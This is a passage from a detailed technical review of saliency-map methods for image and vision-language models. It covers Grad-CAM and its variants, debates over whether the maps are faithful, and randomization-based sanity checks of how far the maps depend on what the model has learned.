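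Many networks have coarser grids. The last maps of GoogLeNet are 7 by 7, so each value covers 1,024 pixels. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's layers to get a 14-by-14 grid. The localization error, counting a hit on any of five guesses, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the network became worse at classification. They credit the finer grid, but they also added a convolutional layer and retrained the network, so the grid may not explain all of the improvement.

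Rescaling removes information as well. Software normally stretches each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which makes a class with a tiny score look as vivid as one with a large score. In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues made an invisible change to a photograph of a cat and a dog, after which VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.9% and "tiger cat" almost none. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it also shows that a bright, well-placed map doesn't mean the network gave the class a high probability.

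### Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

To restore the missing detail, Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a Guided Backpropagation map of the same image. The product is sharp and changes with the class. For "tiger cat", it shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation picture by the Grad-CAM map. Almost all the fine detail comes from the Guided Backpropagation picture, and the Grad-CAM map acts as a soft mask that selects a region of it. Selvaraju and colleagues found the Guided Backpropagation pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer" nearly identical, with both animals in each. The cat's stripes therefore look much the same when the class is "boxer", so their appearance in Guided Grad-CAM is weak evidence that the network used them to recognise a tiger cat, although Selvaraju and colleagues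 say that the method highlights the stripes and that they are important for predicting "tiger cat".

Results for Guided Grad-CAM therefore don't automatically apply to Grad-CAM, or vice versa. For example, Guided Grad-CAM may fail a test of faithfulness because Guided Backpropagation fails it, even though Grad-CAM passes. Participants in the original human studies saw Guided Grad-CAM, so those results may not apply to Grad-CAM alone.

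*Grad-CAM++* (2017) replaces the plain average in step 3 with a weighted average of the positive gradients, to highlight all parts of an object evenly. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the elaborate weights add little. It also reports that some software labelled "Grad-CAM" keeps only positive gradients.

### Vision transformers have no feature maps

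Grad-CAM assumes a convolutional network, but many newer image models are vision transformers. These cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then update each token using information from all the others. Many of these models also have a class token, which gathers information for the classifier and doesn't correspond to any patch.

The usual way to adapt Grad-CAM to vision transformers is to treat the tokens as feature maps. A common model, ViT-B/16, turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patch tokens and one class token, each with 768 numbers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the class token and arranges the other 196 in a 14-by-14 grid. Each of the 768 numbers then has a value at every grid position, like a feature map, and Grad-CAM can proceed as before.

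Choosing a layer is harder in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only the class token. The patch tokens can't affect that token after the last attention step, so their gradients there are zero and the map is blank. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) takes its activations from the end of the last block and averages the gradients of the patch tokens alone. This method can work only if the classifier also uses the patch tokens.

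Some transformers average their patch tokens and pass the result to a linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that CAM applies directly to these models, and the proof that Grad-CAM equals CAM applies too. The score again divides exactly among grid positions. But attention has already mixed the tokens, so a token in the top left corner may carry information from anywhere in the image.

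For other transformers, Grad-CAM has many possible versions. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places in each block to take the activations from, and two ways to weight them, using the gradients of either the patch tokens or the class token. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, so there are 144 possible maps. They drew these maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map. The middle layers often gave more plausible pictures than the last one. One photograph can't establish which version is most faithful, and Wall and colleagues don't claim that it does.

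Researchers rarely specify in their papers which version they used. Wall and colleagues searched two collections of conference papers and one journal in April 2026 and found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that did, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Another 17 cited only a software library. Because authors can choose among many maps, they may publish the one that looks most convincing, even without meaning to.

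The same uncertainty affects comparisons between methods. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), for example, proposes a gradient method for transformers and compares its maps with Grad-CAM's. A comparison like this tests one version of Grad-CAM, and a version that uses a different layer or weighting might do better or worse.

### Maps for words and sentences

Vision-language models handle text as well as images, and often have no fixed list of classes. The lack of a class list is the easier part of adapting Grad-CAM to these models, because the method can use any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues had already applied it to the probability of a whole caption and to a model's answers to questions about pictures.

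CLIP, a vision-language model, turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar they are. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) uses this similarity in place of the class score and computes its gradient with respect to activations in CLIP's image encoder. Changing the text from "a dog" to "a red ball" gives a new map without retraining.

These maps often highlight a dog when the text is "cat" and the image contains no cat. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace the problem to overlap between text embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. Over all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names it averaged 0.59 and was never zero. If a map depends linearly on the text embedding, the map for "cat" must then contain a fainter copy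 of the map for "dog":

map("cat") = similarity × map("dog") + a remainder specific to "cat"

The formula is only approximate for Grad-CAM because it leaves out the final ReLU, but the effect still shows up in measurements. Bilgiç and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for CLIP with hand-marked outlines of objects in 4,276 images. The overlap score was 44.7% when the text named the object in the image and 33.8% when it named something absent. Removing the shared part of the text embedding raised the score for present objects to 51.4% and left the score for absent ones almost unchanged.

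Bilgiç and colleagues call the misplaced highlights hallucinations, which is a fair description if the map is supposed to locate a cat. But if a dog raises the image's similarity to the word "cat", a map that highlights the dog accurately reflects CLIP's score, even if it looks implausible. Their correction explains a different score, one for whatever is distinctive about "cat".

In other models, such as BLIP, the words of a text attend directly to the image patches. The attention values form tables with a row for each word and a column for each patch. Grad-CAM can weight these tables by their gradients to make a separate map for each word. In an example from Wall and colleagues, the map changed considerably with the word and the layer.

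Models that write free-form answers produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for surgical images, uses the score of a single output token as the target. It warns that the resulting map may show where the model focuses but doesn't fully capture its reasoning, and treats such maps as a soft measure. A map for one token also can't explain a whole sentence. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method designed for these models, runs a backward pass for every token in the answer and combines the results into one map. This requires choosing how much each token counts, which Grad-CAM doesn't require for a single class score.

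## Three views on relying on the maps

People can agree on how SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM work but disagree about how far to rely on their maps. The inventors of Grad-CAM thought its maps show what a network used and help people decide when to trust it. Sceptics reply that a convincing picture is no evidence about the network. Others find the question too general, because a map summarises part of a model's behaviour and may suit one job but not another.

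### Maps as evidence of what the network used

Selvaraju and colleagues saw different uses for visual explanations, depending on how well a system performs compared with people. If it is much worse, explanations should help researchers find its faults. If it is about as good, they should help users trust it appropriately, which includes trusting the better of two systems more. If it is far better, as in chess or Go, they might teach people to make better decisions.

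Much of their evidence concerns finding objects. In the pointing game, a method draws a map for a class that people have marked in a photograph, and scores a hit if the brightest point falls on an object of that class. Selvaraju and colleagues made the game harder by drawing maps for a network's top five predicted classes, whether or not those objects were present. A method could reject a class if the map's highest value fell below a threshold, and correctly rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. With a GoogLeNet trained on everyday scenes, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and another method, c-MWP, scored 60.30%.

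On ImageNet, boxes drawn around VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps had an error of 56.5% in the main comparison, against 61.1% for gradient maps and 57.2% for CAM. This error includes every image that the network labels wrongly, and CAM needs a modified network that mislabels more images. Among correctly labelled images, the box missed about 38% of the time for Grad-CAM and 36% for CAM. CAM's boxes were therefore slightly more accurate on these images, and Grad-CAM had the lower overall error because its network classified more images correctly.

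A map that changes sensibly with the answer is more informative than one that matches a hand-drawn outline. Selvaraju and colleagues took a model that answers questions about pictures and drew maps for three possible answers about the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" marked the red lower part, "yellow" marked the yellow cap, and "yellow and red" marked the whole hydrant.

Results over many images were weaker. Across 1,374 question-image pairs, the maps had a rank correlation of 0.136 with records of where people looked. In a later version of the paper, the researchers drew maps for individual words in the captions of 1,000 images, and the brightest point fell on the right object 30.0% of the time.

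### Two human studies, both of Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which class of object a map was drawn for. They used photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset that contained exactly two labelled classes. Forty-three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a map for one of the two classes and had to name the class. They were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Each percentage is based on 90 maps, each rated nine times.

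Someone guessing between two classes would be right half the time, so Guided Backpropagation was no help. This fits the observation that its pictures look almost the same for every class. Guided Grad-CAM did better than guessing, but workers were still wrong on nearly four pictures in ten. Multiplying by the Grad-CAM map dims everything away from the chosen object, so one would expect an improvement from a method that locates objects well. The study did not test whether the network had used the parts that stayed bright.

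In the second study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16 on images that both had labelled correctly. They saw a picture from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. VGG-16 averaged +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The workers could judge only from the pictures, because both networks had given the same answer and their positions were random.

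This is direct evidence that pictures can help people judge which network to trust, but most of the effect appeared without Grad-CAM. The study also compared only one pair of networks. If VGG-16 happens to produce neater pictures than AlexNet, people who like neat pictures would choose it for the wrong reason, and they might also choose an unreliable network with neat pictures.

No worker in either study saw a plain Grad-CAM heatmap. The full paper's abstract says Grad-CAM helped untrained users pick the stronger network, while the short version of the paper correctly credits Guided Grad-CAM. The difference matters because Guided Grad-CAM later failed a randomization test, which checks whether a map changes when random numbers replace the network's weights.

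### The comparison with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by covering one patch of an image at a time and recording how much the class score changed. They then compared this ranking of the patches with the ranking in each method's map, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Over 2,510 images, the average correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for plain Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

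This was their only numerical test of plain Grad-CAM against the network's behaviour instead of human labels or human attention. Grad-CAM scored higher than the older methods, but a rank correlation of 0.254 is low. Its square is about 0.06, so the ranking on a typical map accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the occlusion ranking. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, because the covered patch can lower the score. The result supports the claim that Grad-CAM was more faithful than other methods of the time, but it isn't enough to tell a user whether a particular map is faithful.

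### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a network. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on validation images from the same source but scored only 82% on a test set that the later version of the paper describes as gender-balanced in both classes.

The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%. In the examples they show, the retrained network's maps highlighted a white coat, a stethoscope and short sleeves.

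Here a map suggested a problem, a count of the training images supported it, and a change to the data improved accuracy. The map's contribution is harder to judge. A highlighted face could mean that the network was using gender, but it could also mean that it was using age or a surgical cap. The list of misclassified people pointed to the same fault. More balanced training images would probably have raised accuracy on a balanced test even if nobody had looked at a map. The researchers also did not have a second group look for the fault without a map. The later version of the paper calls the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right.

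### Two readings of a fooled network

The altered photograph of a cat and a dog that VGG-16 labelled "airliner" can support either side. The probability of "boxer", the dog's class, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog.

Selvaraju and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, and the softmax formula gives them some support. Grad-CAM explains the class score, which can stay high while another score rises far above it. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ for "boxer" means the airliner score was about 46 above the boxer score. The attack may have raised the airliner score while barely changing the boxer score. If so, the network still detected a dog, and the map correctly showed where it was.

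On the other reading, the map didn't show the change that mattered. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Saliency Cards* that an input-sensitive method should highlight changed features when the change meaningfully affects the output, and they give an adversarial attack as an example. The boxer map looked fine even though the network's answer had been reversed. In the later version of the Grad-CAM paper, the maps for "airliner" and "space shuttle" seemed to highlight the background. Those maps at least differ from the boxer map, but they don't explain why the network classified a picture of two pets as an airliner.

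The map may do a good job of showing where the evidence for a boxer is without helping to explain why the network classified the image as an airliner. Its stability is therefore poor evidence that it is faithful to the decision.

### Why a convincing map may be no evidence

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that a vivid picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate. They write that gradient methods gave people "the answer we wanted to hear". These methods emphasise edges, which people also notice, so their maps will tend to match human expectations even if they reflect nothing meaningful about the model.

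On this argument, looking right isn't evidence that a map is accurate, because an uninformative map might look just as right. Leavitt and Morcos are also wary of hand-picked examples. Researchers may choose striking maps without meaning to and read their own expectations into the rest, as people do with inkblots.

They ask researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For example, if the nurse classifier relies on hairstyle, editing the hair and leaving the coat alone will change the score. If the score doesn't change, the hypothesis is wrong, no matter how clear the heatmap is. They still call intuition essential, and they accept that researchers can use a map to form a hypothesis and then test it with other methods. On this view, a map's plausibility is not evidence, but it is still welcome if the map has passed other tests.

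One requirement they adopt from Sundararajan and colleagues is that two networks with identical outputs should have identical maps. SmoothGrad meets it on average, because the gradient of the blurred score depends only on the scores, but Grad-CAM does not. If a network ends in average pooling, swapping two positions in all of its last feature maps just before the pooling doesn't change the averages, so every score for every image stays the same. However, a bright spot at one of those positions moves to the other. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a swap, but the example shows that the network's outputs alone can't confirm the assumption that a grid value belongs over a particular part of the photograph.

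Leavitt and Morcos write about saliency methods as a group and cite failures of "many" of them. Those failures put the burden of proof on anyone who relies on a map, but they don't show that Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad fails every test.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation, meaning tests on data from the system's original source and from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve the goals of explainability. They also caution against making explanations a requirement for clinical use. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes a similar complaint from Babic and colleagues that after-the-fact explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false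 impression of knowing a system better.

A doctor looking at one patient's chest X-ray can't tell from a bright patch on the saliency map whether the network responded to a texture, a shape or a scanning artefact, and a doctor who already suspects pneumonia may assume it responded to pneumonia. Validation does give an error rate, but that is an average over many patients, and the doctor still has to judge whether the network is wrong about this one. People hoped that maps would help with that judgement, and validation doesn't replace them for that purpose.

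Critics and supporters of the maps sometimes judge the same behaviour in opposite ways. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* criticises heatmaps for tending to highlight surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts, which correlate with disease in the training data but have no medical relevance. If the network relied on the staples, though, the map was accurate and the fault was in the network. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* treats finding such features as the best use of the maps. It cites a review in which saliency maps showed that many models for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays used erroneous features, such as the marker for a portable machine, which tends to correlate with sicker patients. The cancer-imaging article's stronger objection is that maps rarely separate what drove a prediction from what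 merely correlated with it. If so, a highlighted staple is a reason to check whether the network relied on it, but does not establish that it did.

### Maps as partial summaries

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Boggust and colleagues accept that every explanation must leave something out, and they think that what it should leave out depends on the user. They split faithfulness into three properties: whether a map responds to changes in the input, in the class and in the model. They add seven others, including speed, repeatability and dependence on settings. A "saliency card" documents how a method does on all ten.

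The nine interviewees included machine-learning researchers, a computational biologist and a radiologist. The eight who had used saliency methods chose them largely because the methods were popular. The interviewees' needs conflicted. The biologist wanted few highlights, because colleagues would have to examine the features by hand. A developer of saliency methods wanted to see every relevant feature, so that no spurious correlation stayed hidden. The radiologist wanted the same map every time and feared that a badly chosen setting could lead to deaths. Another developer welcomed variation because it might reveal several sufficient reasons for one decision.

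By these standards, SmoothGrad suits the radiologist less than it suits a researcher who has time to tune the noise. Grad-CAM has no random step, but it needs access to the network's internals, which the biologist often lacked.

A sample of nine people, four of them from the researchers' own professional network, can't show how common these preferences are. Despite their disagreement, six of the eight who ranked the importance of a map responding to changes in the model called it essential, and only one called it unimportant. They were more divided over whether a map should respond to changes in the input, which five called essential and two unimportant. The boxer map on the fooled network would presumably worry some of these users much more than others.

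In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2026), Elisha, Cohen and colleagues classify maps by the question they answer. Given a photograph of a husky, someone might ask why the network predicted "husky", why it predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", or why it predicted a dog at all. The paper classes Grad-CAM as a method for the first kind of question, and warns that people can misinterpret a map if nobody has specified the question.

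Suppose a network scores "husky" as 2 × fur + ears and "shih-tzu" as 2 × fur, where fur and ears are the averages of two equally active feature maps covering different parts of the dog. The Grad-CAM map for "husky" is twice as bright on the fur as on the ears. But the difference between the two scores is the value for ears, so the fur did not affect the choice between the breeds. Using that difference as Grad-CAM's target would remove the fur from the map. Both maps are correct, but the first would mislead a reader who wanted to know why the network preferred "husky" to "shih-tzu".

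*Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* gives clinicians more modest advice, which is to treat Grad-CAM and similar maps "merely as a sanity check" of location. A highlight outside the lungs is a reason to suspect a lung model, but a highlight inside them doesn't show that the model is sound, because it may still have used the wrong feature there.

Defenders of a map can also avoid criticism by calling it fit for some purposes. Unless they name the purpose and test the map on it, no result could count against their claim. Leavitt and Morcos find this fault in the field as a whole.

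### Where the views part

The most widely supported requirement is that a map depend on the model. If a map hardly changes when the network has learned something different, it can't show what the network used or help anyone choose between two networks. Causal relevance is a stricter requirement, because a map can depend closely on the model and still mark a region that could be removed without affecting the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues treated a highlighted face as something the network had used, whereas Leavitt and Morcos would first want to see the output change when the face does.

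People even disagree about whether a stable map is a good sign. Selvaraju and colleagues consider it a strength when a map stays the same after an adversarial attack, but someone who needs the map to be sensitive to the input would see this as a warning. The radiologist was troubled that maps varied between runs, while the developer found the variation interesting.

Someone can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate map, as in the husky example, so correct reading depends on the person as much as the method. Usefulness is a separate question. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* recommends measuring faithfulness, stability and utility separately, and defines utility by whether clinicians make better decisions faster. A map might help a developer notice a hospital marker in a thousand X-rays but not help a doctor with an individual patient.

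## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

If a saliency map depends on what a model has learned about dogs or tumours, the map should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea in 2018, and researchers still argue about the results.

### Resetting the weights and shuffling the labels

The weight-reset test starts with a trained network and its map for one image. The researchers replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and drew the map again. They then reset the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left. Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, took 17 steps, one for each block of layers. They also tried resetting only one layer.

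The shuffled-label test changes the training data instead. The researchers reassigned the training labels at random, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so the network had to memorise them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on small networks, using MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

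"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern in small windows of the two maps. The fourth compares the directions of their edges.

Comparing maps by absolute values instead of signed values can reverse the conclusion. If every value in a map keeps its size but takes a random sign, the rank correlation between the old and new maps is 1 with absolute values and about 0 with signed values. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar effect when they multiplied gradients by the image. After they reset the model's weights, the outline of a bird was still visible and the absolute correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost at once.

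### Which methods passed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, and Adebayo and colleagues list both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network the researchers reset. For a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with entirely random weights.

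When the model was trained on shuffled labels, its gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and its Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for sensible explanations.

SmoothGrad's result on the weight-reset test is less clear. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as a pass, but notes that the map of a bird turned into a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) says that only two methods fully passed both tests.

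Grad-CAM's pass also has an exception. With Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed at the top of the scale, so by this measure its maps changed about as little as those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which failed.

The formula for SSIM suggests a reason. For each window of two maps A and B, it multiplies two factors:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

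Here μ is the average value in the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The last feature maps of Inception v3 are 8 by 8, so each value covers a square about 37 pixels wide on the enlarged Grad-CAM map. The researchers used windows 5 pixels wide, and such a map is nearly flat within a window that small. The variances and the covariance are then tiny, so C₂ dominates and the second factor is close to 1 whether or not the maps agree. The first factor falls where one map is bright and the other dark, but stays near 1 wherever both are dark.

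Adebayo and colleagues tested their four similarity measures on unrelated maps by comparing gradient maps with random pixel noise. Over 50 images, the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four. Because pixel noise isn't smooth, this test can't show how high SSIM would be for two unrelated smooth maps, so Grad-CAM's high score may come largely from its smoothness.

### How an untrained network can trace edges

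A gradient map can show the outline of an object even if the network has never seen a training image. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a final step that adds up all the results. With w for the filter's weights, and a = 1 where a ReLU is on and 0 where it is off, the gradient of the score at pixel (i, j) is:

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σ_k Σ_m a(i + k, j + m) w(k, m)

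The gradient at a pixel depends only on the weights and on which nearby ReLUs are on, not directly on the pixel's brightness. In an evenly lit area, the same ReLUs are on everywhere, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Near an edge, different ReLUs are on, so the gradient changes.

A single row of pixels shows the effect. Let the filter multiply the left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by 2, and let the row continue unchanged at both ends:

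| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter result | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both the bright and the dark area, because 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. It differs only at the four pixels around the edge, where two ReLUs are off. These weights are untrained. This filter would not detect an edge from dark to bright, because every ReLU would stay on, but its mirror image would. A layer with many random filters should detect most edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but do not prove it.

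The example shows that the maps' resemblance to the output of an edge detector is more than a coincidence. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Guided Backpropagation and its variants, whose maps looked most like an edge detector's output, also changed least in the randomization tests. The researchers then blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, and these methods produced much the same maps as before.

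The comparison doesn't prove that an edge-like map is wrong, because a trained network may well rely on edges. But a map that clearly outlines a bird isn't evidence that the network learned anything about birds.

Multiplying a map by the image, as some SmoothGrad software does, adds more structure unrelated to training. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with Integrated Gradients on an Inception network in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third reset layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it. Maps from Integrated Gradients averaged with SmoothGrad, also without the multiplication, changed with the weights too.

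### Does the verdict depend on the pictures?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that matching maps in the weight-reset test may reflect the images more than the saliency method. An MNIST image is blank apart from its digit, so any sensible map will highlight the digit. A random network's map may do so too, because nothing else in the image could produce a signal. They extend the objection to ImageNet, where most photographs have one object near the centre.

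One causal analysis treats the task as a confounder, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers test it on. The task can therefore distort the apparent effect of training on the map. The proposed remedy is to average the difference between the trained and the random network's maps over several tasks.

They designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. The Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both differed from a random network's map. In another task, each image paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. After training, the maps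 highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps covered both halves.

Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation passed these redesigned tests. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

Yona and Greenfeld's results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They give less support for its everyday use, because most people use it on ordinary photographs, where its maps for a trained and a random network still look alike. Averaging over tasks also makes the test lenient, since a method usually passes if its maps differ on a single task. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

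### Faults in the reset and in the scoring

A "saliency method" that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise every time would score almost perfectly on the weight-reset test, because two samples of noise have a covariance of about zero and therefore an SSIM close to zero. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a general version of this result. They conclude that the score can't separate the effect of resetting the network from the noise already present in a map. Gradient maps are noisy, so they score better than they should, as do SmoothGrad maps to a lesser degree.

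They also object that resetting the network from the top leaves much of its behaviour in place. For instance, the trained lower layers still barely respond to the surface of a lake, so a faithful map should show the lake as dark both before and after the reset. Strong activations also tend to remain important. By their formula, if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of equal size, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron in the next layer once that neuron's weights are random.

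This argument applies to Grad-CAM. Resetting the layers above the last feature maps changes the weights α_k but not the maps A_k, so the new Grad-CAM map is a different weighted sum of the same feature maps. A place where many filters respond strongly can easily stay bright. Some of the similarity that SSIM measured may therefore be genuine rather than a flaw in the method.

Skip connections preserve even more. They add a layer's input directly to its output, and networks such as ResNet use them throughout. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should hardly change. This evidence counts mainly against resetting single layers, though, because the top-down version resets the final layer first, and no skip connection in a ResNet bypasses that layer.

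Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than gradient maps in a test that hides image regions, although gradient maps did better in the weight-reset test. They still accept that a map should change when the model changes. They advise using the weight reset as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass it.

### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weight-reset test in two ways. One was to reset layers from the bottom up, so that no trained layers remain below the reset ones.

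One fix removes noise before the comparison by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image. With VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this made gradient maps and SmoothGrad look less sensitive to the reset, while Guided Backpropagation's scores barely changed. That fits the claim that noise had made the gradient methods look more sensitive than they are, but the correction was small. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The fix is also of limited use for SmoothGrad, which already averages over noisy copies.

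The other repair drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the values of a map into bins and computes their entropy, which is higher the more evenly the values spread across the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after a full reset:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If a map's values fill 4 bins evenly before the reset and 8 bins evenly after it, the entropy rises from log 4 to log 8 and the score is 0.5. A map of random noise should score about zero.

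On this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above both gradient maps and SmoothGrad, which reverses the 2018 order. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random noise. This is limited evidence against them because entropy ignores where the values are in the map. If a reset moved a Grad-CAM highlight from a dog to the sky without changing its shape, the score would be zero even though the map now highlighted a different part of the image.

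Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests by whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test and its two revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The revisions usually scored higher than the original, but the rankings are not very dependable under any version. Every method they tried, including Guided Backpropagation, passed on the yes-or-no question.

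Researchers were still using several versions of the test in 2025. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studies satellite and aerial images, uses the entropy test and a check that compares maps for different classes. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) resets the network from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. Maps from the method it proposes lost their structure after the first layer was reset in both directions. Running the test both ways seems a simple way to answer the objection about layer order.

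### Object detectors and transformers

An object detector draws boxes around objects as well as naming them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) reset three detectors and scored the maps by eye on 15 images. They gave higher scores to maps that responded more to the reset. They tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. All four combinations scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, an older detector. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1, and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

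Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. They attribute part of the result to EfficientDet-D0 having no ReLUs, which leaves Guided Backpropagation with nothing to modify and reduces it to the plain gradient. A method can therefore fail on one network and pass on another because it computes something different on each. Adding SmoothGrad changed none of the scores, which suggests that averaging over noisy copies doesn't make an insensitive method more sensitive to what the model has learned. The sample is small, and the paper is inconsistent about Faster R-CNN, describing it in one place as failing and in another as passing with every method.

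Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested BERT, a transformer that classifies text. After they reset its top layer, the Integrated Gradients maps bore little resemblance to the originals. They warn that results for images don't carry over directly to text, and they did not test Grad-CAM.

Skip connections are even more common in vision transformers than in a ResNet. A standard block has two, one around the attention step and one around the small network that follows it (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025, *Disentangling Visual Transformers*), so ViT-B/16, with 12 blocks, has 24. By Binder and colleagues' argument, resetting one block should leave much of the signal intact, so a map that barely changes wouldn't necessarily be at fault. If one of Grad-CAM's transformer versions passed the test, the others might still fail. Grad-CAM passed in 2018 on Inception v3 and a small convolutional network.

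### What a pass proves

If a method passes the test, its maps depend on the model in some way, so it isn't working purely as an edge detector. There is reasonably good evidence that this is true of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. Passing doesn't show that the maps depend on the model in the right way.

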